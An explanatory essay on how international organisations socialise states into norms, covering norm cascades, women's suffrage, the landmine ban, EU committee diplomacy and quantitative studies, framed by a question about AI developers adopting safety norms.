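# Can AI developers be socialised into safety norms as states are by international organisations?

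## What does it mean to say that international organisations socialise states?

In the study of international relations, socialisation is the process by which a state takes on a group's norms through contact with the group. In its simplest form, the claim that international organisations socialise their members is that a state joins for some advantage, such as trade or protection, and at first follows the organisation's rules because it benefits from doing so. Later it follows them because it thinks it should, and it would continue even if the advantage disappeared.

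An international organisation, such as the United Nations, the World Bank or NATO, is a standing body that governments set up by agreement and whose members are states. "State" is shorthand for the ministers, diplomats and civil servants who act in its name, so any change of mind has to be theirs. Compliance means only that a state's conduct matches a rule, for whatever reason.

A socialised state comes to accept a norm, which is a shared standard of proper behaviour for actors of a given kind. The best-known account of how norms spread between states is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). It identifies norms by what people say rather than by whether they comply, because a norm inferred only from compliance could not explain compliance. When someone breaks a norm, others disapprove, and the violator usually offers an excuse. In the 1990s, for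 example, the United States kept explaining why it had to go on using landmines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that it would not have needed to do so without an emerging norm against mines. A norm in this sense need not be good. Slavery lasted as an institution because slaveholders and many others thought it proper.

March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, distinguish two kinds of reasoning that can lead a state to the same act. In the logic of consequences, or cost-based reasoning, the actor starts from what it wants and chooses by expected gains and losses. In the logic of appropriateness, or norm-based reasoning, it starts from a sense of who it is and asks what such an actor ought to do in the situation. Norm-based reasoning can still take careful thought, as when a minister is torn between a duty to allies and a duty to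 refugees. Socialisation is complete when the actor has internalised the norm, meaning that it follows the norm without weighing rewards and penalties and, in the extreme case, without noticing that it has a choice.

### What contact changes: costs or wants

Rationalists take what a state wants as given. They argue that membership in an international organisation changes a state's behaviour by changing its incentives, for example through loans and sanctions, and by giving it better information about what other members are doing. Constructivists hold that contact can change what the state wants. Checkel (2001), in *International Institutions and Socialization in the New Europe*, describes this as the ability of institutions to transform the interests and identities of states. Constructivists see politics as partly a process in which people who are unsure what they want learn new interests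 from those they deal with.

Rationalists and constructivists often predict the same conduct. Suppose a government stops jailing journalists because a trading bloc will not admit it otherwise, and ten years later the country is a member and the journalists are still free. A rationalist would explain this by the value of membership and a constructivist by a change of mind, and the record of compliance is consistent with both. Their predictions differ when the incentives change. If the bloc loses its power to punish, the rationalist expects the arrests to resume as soon as they would be useful, while the constructivist expects officials to find the idea repugnant or not to think of it at all. The best evidence for internalisation therefore comes from cases where keeping a norm has become disadvantageous, and years of compliance without such a test are only weak evidence.

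Rational choice and constructivism are less opposed than their labels suggest. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that rational choice theory does not require people to want only money and power. A theorist can include a concern for reputation, or for strangers, in an actor's utility function, the formula that ranks outcomes by how much the actor wants them. It is much harder to model how the function itself might change in the course of an argument. New information may change a calculating actor's strategy, but not the underlying preferences. Constructivist accounts involve calculation too, since people who campaign for new norms plan carefully how to change what other people want. Finnemore and Sikkink call this "strategic social construction", and they think it is a mistake to treat norms and rationality as opposites.

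### The life cycle of a norm

Their model divides the spread of a successful norm into three stages, emergence, cascade and internalisation. Emergence gives way to cascade at a tipping point, when a large enough share of states has adopted the norm that most of the others follow. Each stage has its own actors, motives and mechanism, so whether states follow norms out of interest or conviction may depend on the stage.

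Norms emerge through the work of what Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, people or organisations that try to persuade others to adopt a new norm. The rule that armies must spare medics and the wounded goes back to the Genevan banker Henry Dunant, whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very hard to explain the motives of such people without reference to empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea, though they accept that many are pursuing interests that others in their position have not yet recognised, as when most women did not at first share the suffragists' view of what was good for women.

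At this stage, norm entrepreneurs rely on persuasion, and they have to overcome norms already in place. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war, and convince them that they could spare the wounded and still win. The choice of words matters a good deal. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little progress while the name invited comparison with an accepted practice for boys, but they gained support once they spoke of mutilation and violence against women. Sometimes norm entrepreneurs have to behave improperly on purpose, as the suffragettes did when they broke the windows of government buildings and refused to pay taxes.

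Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Some build their own, as Dunant did. Others work inside a standing international organisation, whose staff and structure then shape the norm. At the World Bank, norms about poverty and basic needs met resistance from the bank's own economists because nobody could quantify many of the costs and benefits. An organisation like the World Bank has leverage over weak states that need its resources, but campaigners who face a powerful state can rarely coerce it and have to persuade it. Finnemore and Sikkink add that governments usually write the norm into a treaty or an organisation's rules before it spreads widely, which settles what counts as a breach and how other states should respond.

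In the **cascade** stage, which follows the tipping point, states adopt the norm faster, many of them without domestic pressure. Early adopters, international organisations and networks of campaigners now socialise other states by praising those that conform and censuring those that do not, often with material rewards and sanctions as well. They also monitor compliance. After governments signed the first Geneva Convention, for example, the Red Cross helped them teach the new rules to their soldiers, and it collected and published reports of violations.

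Three motives make governments respond. The first is legitimacy. Citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it, so approval abroad helps a government stay in power. The second is conformity, the wish to show that one belongs. The third is esteem, since leaders want to think well of themselves and want others to think well of them. Finnemore and Sikkink draw their evidence for the last two motives from experiments with individuals, some of whom will say something plainly false to avoid contradicting a group. They concede that such findings are difficult to apply to states.

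A government that adopts a norm to stay in office is weighing consequences, even if they are social. Of these motives, only the wish to think well of oneself comes close to conviction. A norm cascade can therefore be complete among states that have internalised very little, and a long list of adopters is poor evidence of what any of them believes. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (Checkel, 2005) considers three mechanisms by which membership might move officials from calculation to belief: strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion.

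**Internalisation** is the last stage, in which people no longer debate the norm. Hardly anyone now argues about whether women should vote or whether slavery is useful. The actors are professionals and the bureaucracies that employ them, and the mechanism is training and habit. Medical schools teach doctors to put life first, armies teach soldiers to give it up for certain ends, and the doctors and soldiers bring these priorities to the offices where they later make decisions. An older theory of European integration also relied on habit. It held that officials who meet often over technical tasks come to trust one another, and that this trust slowly changes whom they identify with, without anyone setting out to change their values. There is little motive left to describe at this stage, because officials no longer weigh the alternative. The strongest norms are therefore the hardest to observe,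 since people do not discuss them.

Nothing guarantees that a norm will pass through all three stages. Many never reach the tipping point.

### One third, and the right third

Finnemore and Sikkink offer two hypotheses about the point at which a norm tips. The first is that this rarely happens before about one third of the states in the system have adopted the norm. The second is that it matters which states adopt it. Some are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A promise to give up landmines means little from a country that neither makes nor uses any. A state may also be critical because of its moral standing. They illustrate both hypotheses with women's suffrage and the ban on landmines, though neither case fits the model neatly.

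#### Women's suffrage

Finnemore and Sikkink date the emergence of the women's suffrage norm from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, an early meeting for women's rights in the United States. An international campaign began only in 1904, with the founding of the International Women's Suffrage Association. By 1930, more than eighty years after Seneca Falls, twenty states had given women the vote, roughly a third of those then in existence. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The pace rose from about one state every four years, counting from 1848, to more than two a year. The increase is smaller if we count from 1890, when the underlying statistics begin, but the later pace is still nearly five times the earlier one.

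A world war or the end of an empire could produce such a jump without any socialisation, so the speed alone proves little. The better evidence is that the causes of adoption changed. *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997) analysed 133 countries between 1890 and 1990 and found that national politics and national organisations became less influential over the century, while international links became more so. On Finnemore and Sikkink's reading of this work, no country before 1930 gave women the vote without strong pressure from a domestic movement, but afterwards countries did so without it. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were first, ten to twenty years before Britain and the United States, so the great powers did not lead the change.

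In the more recent *Women & the Vote*, Teele (2020) counts more than thirty countries with equal suffrage by 1930. Some of the difference from the earlier count may come from what each scholar counts as a country, since Teele's figures cover 177 countries and include neighbours of Finland that later became part of the Soviet Union. Still, the threshold is a loose guide, because it moves by half when the list of countries changes.

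The routes to reform raise a larger doubt about whether peer pressure among states spread women's suffrage. In 28 per cent of the countries that enfranchised women, a conqueror or a colonial power imposed the change. In the statistics, these cases look like international influence without a domestic movement, which is the pattern expected of a cascade, but nobody in those countries had to be persuaded. In the largest group, 44 per cent, some men already had the vote. Teele argues that politicians there extended it to women when they faced close contests and expected women to vote for them, provided that a movement had already put the matter on the agenda and could help to mobilise the new voters. On this account, the politicians were weighing gains and losses in seats. Teele's evidence fits the final stage of the life cycle much better, because since 1950 every new constitution that gave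 men the vote has given it to women on the same terms. The case is strong evidence that a norm can become taken for granted across the world, but weaker evidence that peer pressure spread it.

#### The landmine ban

The second case, the banning of landmines, moved faster than the first, taking years rather than generations. Six non-governmental organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. The Red Cross, which had been treating the casualties, joined the call for a ban and tried to persuade soldiers as well as the public. It commissioned a study of how useful mines had been over 55 years, and the military officers who wrote the study's conclusion judged that the harm to people far outweighed the limited military value. In 1995 Belgium became the first state to outlaw mines.

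The number of states supporting a ban then rose quickly. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Commemorating the 20th Anniversary of the Negotiation, Adoption and Signing* (2017) records that fifty states declared their support at a conference in Ottawa in October 1996. At the conference, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged governments to return within a year to sign a treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink count sixty supporters, about a third of all states, in May 1997. Ninety-seven states signed a declaration of intent in Brussels that June. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" the treaty in December.

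They did not. Nearly all of them signed, which announces an intention. Ratification, which binds, came later. The depositary's list in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* shows 121 signatures on 3 and 4 December 1997 and two more by the end of the month. Maresca (2009), in *A Global Ban on Landmines*, likewise gives 121 for the conference and names the only three states that also ratified there: Canada, Ireland and Mauritius. (Other accounts put the signatures at 122.)

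The slip matters because where the tipping point falls, at one third of states or elsewhere, depends on what one counts as adoption. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a treaty's entry into force may be a useful sign that a norm has reached critical mass. This treaty needed forty ratifications and entered into force on 1 March 1999, fifteen months after the supposed cascade. Counting votes for a UN resolution would instead put the tipping point earlier, since in December 1996, five months before the count of sixty, the General Assembly voted 154 to none for an international agreement to ban mines. The norm did spread rapidly, and 162 states had accepted the ban by 2017, though five European states gave notice of withdrawal in 2025.

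France and Britain both produced mines, and their decision in mid-1997 to support the landmine treaty may well have helped to bring on the rush of signatures. South Africa under Nelson Mandela had little of their industrial weight but great moral standing, and its support impressed other African states in particular. The norm spread even though the United States refused to sign. The Arms Control Association's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty* reports that American, Chinese and Russian delegates attended the signing only as observers. Finnemore and Sikkink conclude that a cascade needs some critical states but not all of them. That seems right if the measure is the number of adopters. But their test for a critical state is whether its absence compromises the norm's purpose, and a country that uses mines meets that test. Most of the world can therefore adopt a norm while some of the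 actors whose conduct it most needs to change do not.

### What the model leaves unexplained

Finnemore and Sikkink write that scholars have convincing quantitative evidence that norms tip, but no theory of why and no criteria for predicting where, when or how it will happen. They call both of their hypotheses tentative. Both also rest on norms that succeeded, and a proper test of a threshold would need norms that failed too, including any norm that reached a third of its population and stopped. If a fifth of the relevant actors have adopted a new norm, the model cannot be used to predict whether the rest will follow. Finnemore and Sikkink also say that their field has no good theoretical treatment of persuasion, which is the mechanism of the model's whole first stage.

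They say more about which norms spread, though again as hypotheses for others to test. Clear and specific norms should spread better than vague ones, and so should norms that campaigners can tie to something people already accept. States that feel insecure about their standing should adopt new norms most eagerly. Earlier work by Sikkink and Margaret Keck expects success for norms against bodily harm to innocent people, especially where the chain from cause to injury is short, and for norms of equal legal opportunity. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, run by many of the same people, failed. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, is sceptical that a norm's content explains its success. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than others that armies use freely, yet only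 they became the subject of such a prohibition.

The same terms used for states now come up in discussions of companies. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Such a policy might be an early step in the development of a norm, or a low-effort response to outside pressure. The question is which of the steps from following a norm for advantage to following it out of conviction exist among rival companies.

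## How can membership turn a calculation of costs into a norm?

Much of the detailed research on this question studies officials in European institutions. Checkel's three mechanisms (strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion) are easiest to tell apart by looking at one small rule. In some European Union (EU) committees, members think it bad form to call a vote even when they have the numbers to win it, so they keep talking until everyone can accept the result. An ambassador from a new member state might stop calling for votes after a year or so through any of the three mechanisms.

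### Three reasons to stop calling for votes

An ambassador who has stopped forcing votes may be calculating. She has noticed that when ambassadors need a favour, colleagues help those who wait and ignore those who force votes. She still believes, as she did when she arrived, that a majority is entitled to win. If colleagues stopped doing her favours, she would go back to calling votes whenever it suited her country.

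If she is playing a role, she has learnt how ambassadors on this committee behave, and she does the same. She no longer works out what each vote would bring her, so she would probably keep to the custom after the favours stopped. She may still think it slow and faintly absurd. But her role is specific to this setting, so in another organisation, where people vote all the time, she would vote too.

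In normative suasion, her colleagues' arguments have convinced her that it is unfair to outvote a country on a matter its public cares about. She would keep to the custom even without the favours. She would also defend it to her own foreign minister, who might want to win the vote and doubt her loyalty.

Checkel (2013), in *Socialization and Organized Political Violence*, sorts the results of socialisation into two types. In Type I, a person has learnt enough about a role to do what the group expects, whether or not she likes or agrees with it. She consciously plays a part instead of consciously calculating. In Type II, she accepts the group's norms as the right thing to do, and she may take on its interests or even its identity. Only Type II is full internalisation, and an ambassador who merely calculates belongs to neither type.

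This leaves the role of calculation uncertain. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* includes it among the mechanisms that might promote socialisation, yet by itself it changes only conduct. Checkel asks where rational choice stops and social construction begins if calculation is part of the process. One plausible answer is that officials first take part because they want the favours, and stay long enough to learn a role that after a few years they would play without them. They may still play it well for a whole career without coming to agree with it.

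### Copying, status and conformity

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist who studies China, categorised socialisation differently in *Social States* (2008), which follows Chinese diplomacy in security institutions from 1980 to 2000. When China joined the disarmament negotiations in Geneva in 1980, its diplomats had little experience of arms control. They began by mimicking how other delegations organised themselves and presented their positions, since that was the safest way to get by in an unfamiliar place.

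Johnston's second process, social influence, works through praise and disapproval. His main example is the treaty banning nuclear tests, which China signed in 1996. Chinese specialists knew that a ban would keep their arsenal behind those of the United States and Russia, which had tested far more often. Johnston argues that China signed largely because it cared about its standing among states whose approval it wanted. He finds persuasion mainly among the Chinese officials who handled the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue among Asian and Pacific states. These officials distrusted multilateral security talks at first but came to argue for them within their government.

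In *How to Influence States* (2004), the lawyers Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks emphasise conformity. Alongside coercion and persuasion, they describe acculturation, in which people adopt the beliefs and habits of those around them because being out of step is uncomfortable. A persuaded official has weighed a norm's content and agrees with it, whereas an acculturated official needs only to see that a group she cares about holds it. Because the pressure is to resemble the other members, states that conform in this way often copy the usual laws and ministries without changing their practice, a pattern sociologists call decoupling.

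| Why officials comply | Checkel | Johnston | Goodman and Jinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, market access or threats | Strategic calculation | Outside his scheme | Coercion |
| Praise, status or fear of disapproval | Strategic calculation | Social influence | Acculturation |
| Learning or copying what members do | Role playing | Mimicking | Acculturation |
| Agreement with the reasons | Normative suasion | Persuasion | Persuasion |

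The three schemes agree on persuasion and differ most over status. *The Janus Face of Brussels* (Lewis 2005) uses Checkel's scheme and counts an official who follows a custom to gain influence among colleagues as calculating. Goodman and Jinks would say that such an official may already be undergoing acculturation, which they treat as a form of socialisation. Role playing and mimicking also correspond only loosely, since a role player knows what the group expects of her, while a mimic may know only how the others behave. So two scholars who report that an organisation socialised its members may mean different things.

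### How a government can trap itself

These schemes classify motives but explain little about how one replaces another. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink offered an account of this gradual shift in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). Their spiral model begins with a repressive government, such as one that jails journalists, and a network of campaigners at home and abroad.

When campaigners first publicise the arrests, the government denies the charge and tells outsiders that its treatment of journalists is none of their business. Even this is a small concession, because a government that felt no pressure would not bother to answer. If donors then hold back aid, it makes insincere tactical concessions, such as freeing a few well-known prisoners, receiving a delegation and announcing that it respects the freedom of the press. Later it may accept the norm formally by ratifying a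 treaty, amending the constitution and opening an office for complaints. In the last phase, officials comply out of habit.

A government becomes trapped while it is making tactical concessions. For example, a minister praises press freedom to get aid restored. The next time the police arrest an editor, local campaigners quote the minister's words, which is a little safer now that foreigners are watching. The government can no longer dismiss the norm as a foreign idea. It has to argue that the editor was a spy or that the police exceeded their orders, and both defences take the norm for granted. Each time the government argues this way, abandoning the norm becomes more embarrassing. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink think that officials who have to argue like this for long enough may come to believe what they are saying.

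Until that happens, though, the ministers are still weighing costs. Checkel (2001), in *Why Comply?*, makes much the same objection. In the early phases, leaders change their behaviour but not their preferences, so a rationalist can easily explain their compliance. In the later phases, leaders may reflect and adopt new preferences, but Checkel complains that the model does not make clear why they can do so only after campaigners have put pressure on them. The trap also requires somebody to hold the minister to his words. In a country with no opposition, independent court or free press to quote him, people may simply forget what he said.

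### Ambassadors behind closed doors

Unlike the spiral model, which depends on publicity, the case of persuasion that Lewis describes depends on privacy. COREPER, the Committee of Permanent Representatives, consists of the member states' ambassadors to the EU and their deputies. It meets every week to prepare the work of the Council, in which national ministers pass laws, and the ministers approve without discussion much of what it settles. Members stay for about five years on average, and do some of their hardest bargaining over lunches with no note-takers or interpreters. The German ambassador Dietrich von Kyaw joked that people at home called him the permanent traitor (*ständiger Verräter*) instead of the permanent representative (*ständiger Vertreter*).

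Between 1996 and 2003 Lewis conducted 118 interviews with people in and around the committee. Newcomers told him they had at first seen their colleagues as opponents, then learnt that reading out their instructions achieved nothing. They picked up unwritten rules. Members return favours over the long run, speak frankly, try to understand one another's difficulties at home, seek consensus even where a majority would do, and drop demands that nobody else finds convincing. Sometimes they help one another manage their own capitals. An ambassador with impossible instructions may ask the others to exaggerate their opposition, so that he can report a defeat and get new instructions.

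A rationalist would call this good diplomacy. To find out whether there was more to it, Lewis examined the negotiations over a 1994 law that gave EU citizens living in another member state the right to vote and stand in its local elections. Norms seemed unlikely to prevail over self-interest in this case, because about 5.3 million people stood to gain the vote, most member states had to amend their constitutions, and the proposal met more public opposition in a 1993 survey than any other proposal for EU action. The law also needed unanimous approval, and six countries asked for exemptions or considered asking.

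Luxembourg got an exemption easily because citizens of other member states made up nearly 30 per cent of its electorate. Denmark wanted to keep a rule that foreigners must live there for three years before voting. The others objected that Danes faced no such rule, and Denmark eventually dropped the matter. Greece raised the idea informally with its colleagues, found little sympathy and never made a formal request. Austria asked twice. The first time nobody replied, and the second time von Kyaw, who was in the chair, told the Austrian ambassador sharply that he did not have to explain the logic to him.

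Belgium waited until last and asked for a session with only the ambassadors in the room. New voters could have tipped the balance between its language communities in some towns, and its ambassador said the Flemish chamber would never accept the law without an exemption. Belgium got the exemption. One ambassador from a large state recalled thinking the request stupid at first, then becoming convinced that Belgium had a real problem.

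The committee granted France a narrow exemption for local offices that take part in electing the French Senate. France also wanted a cap on council seats for foreigners in towns where they made up more than a fifth of the voters. According to Lewis, the French ambassador came to think that such a cap was incompatible with equal treatment, and that helping Belgium was right. He gave up the cap and then used his seniority to persuade his foreign minister to accept the result.

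Lewis treats the countries that dropped unconvincing demands as Type I cases because they did what the group expected. His strongest example of Type II is the French ambassador, who changed his mind and risked trouble in Paris by acting on his new view.

Much of the argument rests on the fact that nobody threatened a veto. Lewis reasons that Denmark, France, Greece and Austria could all have done so, and that ordinary hard bargainers would have. But Austria had no vote to withhold, because it joined the EU only in January 1995, after the ministers had adopted the law. The other three had reason to hold back, because the ambassadors feared that one exemption too many would bring demands from everyone, and they had a treaty deadline of 31 December to meet. A government acting only on calculation would also have made no threat if it wanted a law more than its own exemption.

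The French ambassador's conduct is better evidence, because he took a risk for no obvious return. But Lewis reconstructs it from interviews held between 1997 and 2003, and a diplomat may prefer to remember that he honestly changed his mind rather than that he lost. The evidence also covers only one man. His minister accepted the outcome, but that does not show that anyone in Paris had come to believe in it.

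Lewis claims only a partial change. He found little sign that members followed the committee's norms automatically, and the British followed them selectively when they objected to a policy on principle. He expects ambassadors to return to counting votes and threatening vetoes if the committee loses its privacy or its wide agenda. A norm of this kind can survive the loss of rewards but still depend on the setting in which people learnt it. *Social Mechanisms and the Quality of Cooperation* (Checkel, 2004) likewise reports little evidence that officials "go native" in EU institutions.

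### Where persuasion is most likely

In *Why Comply?*, Checkel draws on research in social psychology for five conditions that should favour persuasion, and calls them preliminary. People are easier to persuade when they face something new or uncertain, such as a crisis or a serious policy failure, because these give them reason to think again. It helps if they hold few settled beliefs that contradict the message. The persuader should be a respected member of a group the listeners belong to or want to join, and should argue seriously instead of lecturing or making demands. The conversation should be private and away from party politics. Lewis adds intense and sustained contact to the list. An industry body hoping to persuade AI developers would need similar conditions.

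Frequent contact alone is probably the least reliable of them. Checkel notes that the idea that contact alone makes people identify with a group comes from laboratory experiments and has found little support elsewhere. COREPER's members meet often, but they also handle almost the whole range of EU business together, so an ambassador who gives way on voting rights one week may need help on fishing quotas the next.

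Privacy matters because people are more likely to posture in front of an audience. One ambassador told Lewis that he sometimes presented a position he knew was unrealistic because his finance minister needed it on record, then dropped it when nobody supported him. Backing down would have been much harder on television. But privacy also keeps out the journalists and campaigners the spiral model relies on. An organisation that wants its members to speak freely may therefore have to give up some of the publicity that would hold them to their promises.

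Newcomers are not always easy to persuade. Austria, which was still waiting to join the EU during these talks, was among the hardest countries to persuade. Persuasion seems to depend on whether people already have settled views on the subject, and a diplomat who is new to a committee can still carry firm instructions from an old ministry. Checkel compared how Germany and newly independent Ukraine responded in the 1990s to European norms that favoured more inclusive citizenship. Germany still had a 1913 citizenship law based on descent, and pressure and calculation explained more of its response. Persuasion seemed to play a larger part in Ukraine, where many officials were new to the issue. The comparison covers only two cases, and Checkel calls it a plausibility probe rather than a test.

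When the Austrian ambassador asked for a reason, von Kyaw responded with a rebuke, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to argue without threats. A group can enforce a norm by humiliating a member as well as by convincing one. In 2013 Checkel conceded that his project on European institutions had neglected power, and that a search for the word "power" in the resulting book found almost nothing.

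### Telling conviction from calculation

One fair objection is that compliance looks the same from outside whichever mechanism produced it. Because of this difficulty, Zürn and Checkel (2005), in *Getting Socialized to Build Bridges*, interpreted each case study in Checkel's project twice, once as rationalists and once as constructivists. They concluded that rational choice has much to contribute to the study of socialisation. Lewis has the same difficulty with Portugal, which abstained when it could have used its veto. Portugal disliked exemptions because so many of its citizens lived in other member states. Lewis explains the abstention at one point as a calculated investment in goodwill, and at another as conduct that fits norm-based reasoning better.

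Lewis proposes four signs that officials are doing more than calculating: they hold back even when they have a veto, follow informal rules that nobody enforces, help others without expecting a return, and give up demands that fail to convince the group. To use any of these signs, the researcher must know that there is no hidden calculation behind the conduct. The signs are also better at ruling out calculation than at distinguishing a role player from a believer. To tell these two apart, Lewis looks for officials who take up a colleague's argument and defend it to their own superiors, at some risk to themselves.

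Another approach is to listen to the reasons people give. For *Why Comply?*, Checkel interviewed 85 people, some of them more than once, and compared their answers with published material and confidential documents. He argues that someone who only pretends to agree will tend to offer different justifications in different settings, while a persuaded person's reasons will stay the same. An imitator will have few reasons to offer. But people who accept a norm most deeply may also give few reasons. In his 2013 paper, Checkel expects people who have internalised a norm to say that this is just how they do things. An interviewer who hears that answer cannot tell whether the person is imitating others or has internalised the norm without knowing whether they once thought otherwise.

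Researchers therefore need to know what officials believed before they joined. Checkel points out that many studies of military socialisation mistakenly credited the army with teaching recruits values they already held when they enlisted. Lewis partly guards against this mistake by interviewing newcomers and going back to some of them later.

The clearest way to distinguish these reasons for following a norm would be to remove its supports one at a time. An official who calculates should drop the norm when the rewards stop, unless she expects a later benefit from keeping it. One who cares about her standing should drop it when nobody can see what she does. A role player should keep it in both cases but drop it when she moves to a group that expects something else, while someone who accepts the norm as right should try to keep it even there. *Socialization and violence* (Checkel, 2017) treats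 this last case as open, since norms persist to varying degrees in people who leave a group. Testing the ambassador this way would mean following her to her next post, where decisions are made by vote, and seeing whether she objects the first time a majority overrides a country on something its public cares about.

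## How good is the evidence that international organisations change what states want?

Lewis knew the French ambassador's committee well enough to judge whether one man had changed his mind. Researchers can't interview the officials of 150 governments over forty years, so larger tests rely on public records of how governments vote, what their leaders tell the United Nations and how their police treat prisoners. The most useful studies look for patterns that calculation alone would be unlikely to produce.

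### Do members grow more alike?

If contact through international organisations changes what states want, two states that belong to many of the same organisations should come to want more similar things. Bearce and Bondanella (2007), in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence*, tested this on pairs of states, both worldwide and within regions, and found strong statistical support. A rationalist might attribute the convergence to organisations giving their members better information, but Bearce and Bondanella argue that information would act quickly, whereas the convergence they found was slow.

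They also report that organisations with little formal structure had no effect, and that the effect weakened as one state in a pair became more powerful than the other. They connect this second finding to the theory that great powers use organisations to coerce. The weaker effect in unequal pairs also counts against one rival explanation of their main result, that strong states simply coerced weak ones into agreeing with them. If that were so, the most unequal pairs should have converged the most.

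Bondanella (2009), in *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Determinants of Member State Interest Convergence*, went on to ask which features of an organisation make its members' interests converge. She expected more convergence in organisations that had more internal bodies and covered more issues, because their officials would meet more often, and her results broadly supported this. A shared culture strengthened the effect, but similar political systems had the opposite effect to the one she predicted. She also warned that an official can absorb a committee's customs without the state changing how it defines its interests.

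The weak point of the 2007 study is that it measures states' interests by their votes in the UN General Assembly, and states that vote alike may still want different things. States sometimes vote as an aid donor wishes, and many vote in blocs. Diplomats at the UN interviewed for *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Have a Socialization Effect on Member State Preferences?* (Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin, 2021) said that the EU members meet every morning during Assembly sessions to agree on their votes. A German official recalled that when Cyprus wanted to abstain on a resolution about Georgia, the other members lobbied it and told it that it was blocking consensus.

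Human rights records are harder for a state to adjust to please fellow members. In *The Company You Keep*, Brian Greenhill (2010) examined 137 countries between 1982 and 2000. According to Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, he compared each country's treatment of its citizens with the earlier records of its fellow members in international organisations, and found a strong correlation. Entry conditions could not explain much of it, because few organisations offer enough to make a government change its conduct to join. Greenhill concluded that which states belong to an organisation matters more than its official purpose.

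*Norm Diffusion in IGO Networks* (Greenhill 2012) supports the same point by comparing laws on women's rights and gay rights in more than 130 states. Although 185 states had ratified a treaty on women's rights and there was no treaty on gay rights, both kinds of law spread with similar ease through shared membership of international organisations. A legal obligation therefore does not seem to be necessary for such laws to spread. Greenhill leaves open whether governments gave in to social pressure or came to agree with their peers.

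States may also become members of the same organisations because they are already alike. Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The forces of attraction*, found that economic organisations substantially favour states with a similar foreign policy when they choose whom to admit. A correlation between members could therefore come from selection rather than influence. To separate the two, a researcher has to observe the same state before, during and after its membership.

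### The timing test

Weyrauch and Steinert (2021) used the dates on which states join and leave international organisations to test whether membership changes what governments want. A government that cares only about the benefits of membership should improve its record shortly before it applies, do no more than it must while it is a member, and slip back if it leaves. If its officials gradually come to share the other members' views, its record should instead improve over the years of membership and stay better after it leaves.

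They added a check for governments that only want to look better. Such a government can stop jailing its opponents openly and instead make them disappear, which outsiders find harder to trace to the state. Argentina made this switch in the 1970s while foreigners were pressing it to release political prisoners. A government that had come to reject repression would have no reason to prefer one kind of abuse to another.

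The data cover 73 organisations between 1965 and 2014. Weyrauch and Steinert included only states that joined during those years with a worse human rights record than the average member, and measured how the gap changed from year to year.

| What to look at | If the state is calculating | If its views are changing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joining | Sudden improvement | No special change | Slight improvement |
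| During membership | No steady trend | Gradual improvement | Gradual but small improvement |
| After leaving | Return to the old record | Improvement lasts | No systematic change, in 37 exits |
| Kinds of abuse | More disappearances | All kinds decline | The gap narrows for all kinds |

The results fit a change in states' views better than strategic calculation. The effect is small, but the researchers argue that membership is only one of many influences on repression and that the scores they use rarely change much.

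The evidence depends heavily on only 37 exits, so the margin of error is wide and a fair amount of backsliding could go unnoticed. Weyrauch and Steinert point out that states tend to leave an organisation because they disagree with it, so leavers should be the most likely to relapse. That is a good argument, but a state that leaves one organisation usually stays in several others, so it keeps many of the same peers and reasons to please them.

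The gradual improvement could also have other causes. Incentives can build up slowly, as when a country's trade with fellow members grows and offending them puts more of it at risk each year. Some of the states studied will also have had an unusually bad record just before they joined, because of a coup or a rebellion that later passed, and would probably have moved back towards the average anyway. This could explain some improvement in the early years of membership, but is less convincing for improvement that continues for decades.

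The definition of a change of views is broad enough to include officials who learn from other members how to reform a police force and then do so. These officials may always have wanted less torture but not known how to achieve it, in which case the organisation changed what they knew but not what they wanted. A rationalist could accept that result.

It is also puzzling that organisations devoted to human rights had no significant effect on new members' records, while other organisations did. Weyrauch and Steinert, like Greenhill, think that the members' own records matter more than the organisation's subject. They observe that the International Organisation of Vine and Wine may have a stronger human rights culture than the UN Human Rights Council, which has had serious abusers among its members. But it is hard to see how delegates who meet to discuss wine would change what happens in their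 countries' prisons. Weyrauch and Steinert suggest that delegates may persuade ministers at home or become ministers themselves, but acknowledge that they have no evidence on these steps. They conclude only that calculation is not the whole explanation.

### Speeches before and after joining the EU

Chelotti and colleagues applied a similar idea of timing to one organisation, but their measure was the speech on the state of the world that a leader or senior minister from each country gives to the UN General Assembly every September. Unlike votes, these speeches decide nothing, and the diplomats they interviewed said that EU members do not coordinate them. One German official called the speech the most sovereign thing a country does at the UN. The speeches are therefore better evidence of a government's own priorities than votes are.

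The method treats a speech as a collection of words. For each year from 1971 to 2014, a computer program compared how often each country's speech used particular words with how often the EU's and Russia's speeches used them, then placed the country on a scale between the two. A second scale ran from the EU to the United States. Chelotti and colleagues could then see whether a country moved towards the EU when it applied, when the EU accepted it as a candidate, or when it became a member.

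Membership had the largest effect in every version. Among 41 European countries, it was associated with a shift of 0.30 points towards the EU on the Russian scale. The shifts for applying (0.08) and candidacy (0.11) were not distinguishable from zero. On the American scale, the shifts were 0.38 for membership, 0.10 for applying and 0.18 for candidacy, and the shift for candidacy was distinguishable from zero. In later years, members kept moving towards the EU on the Russian scale and did not drift back on the American scale.

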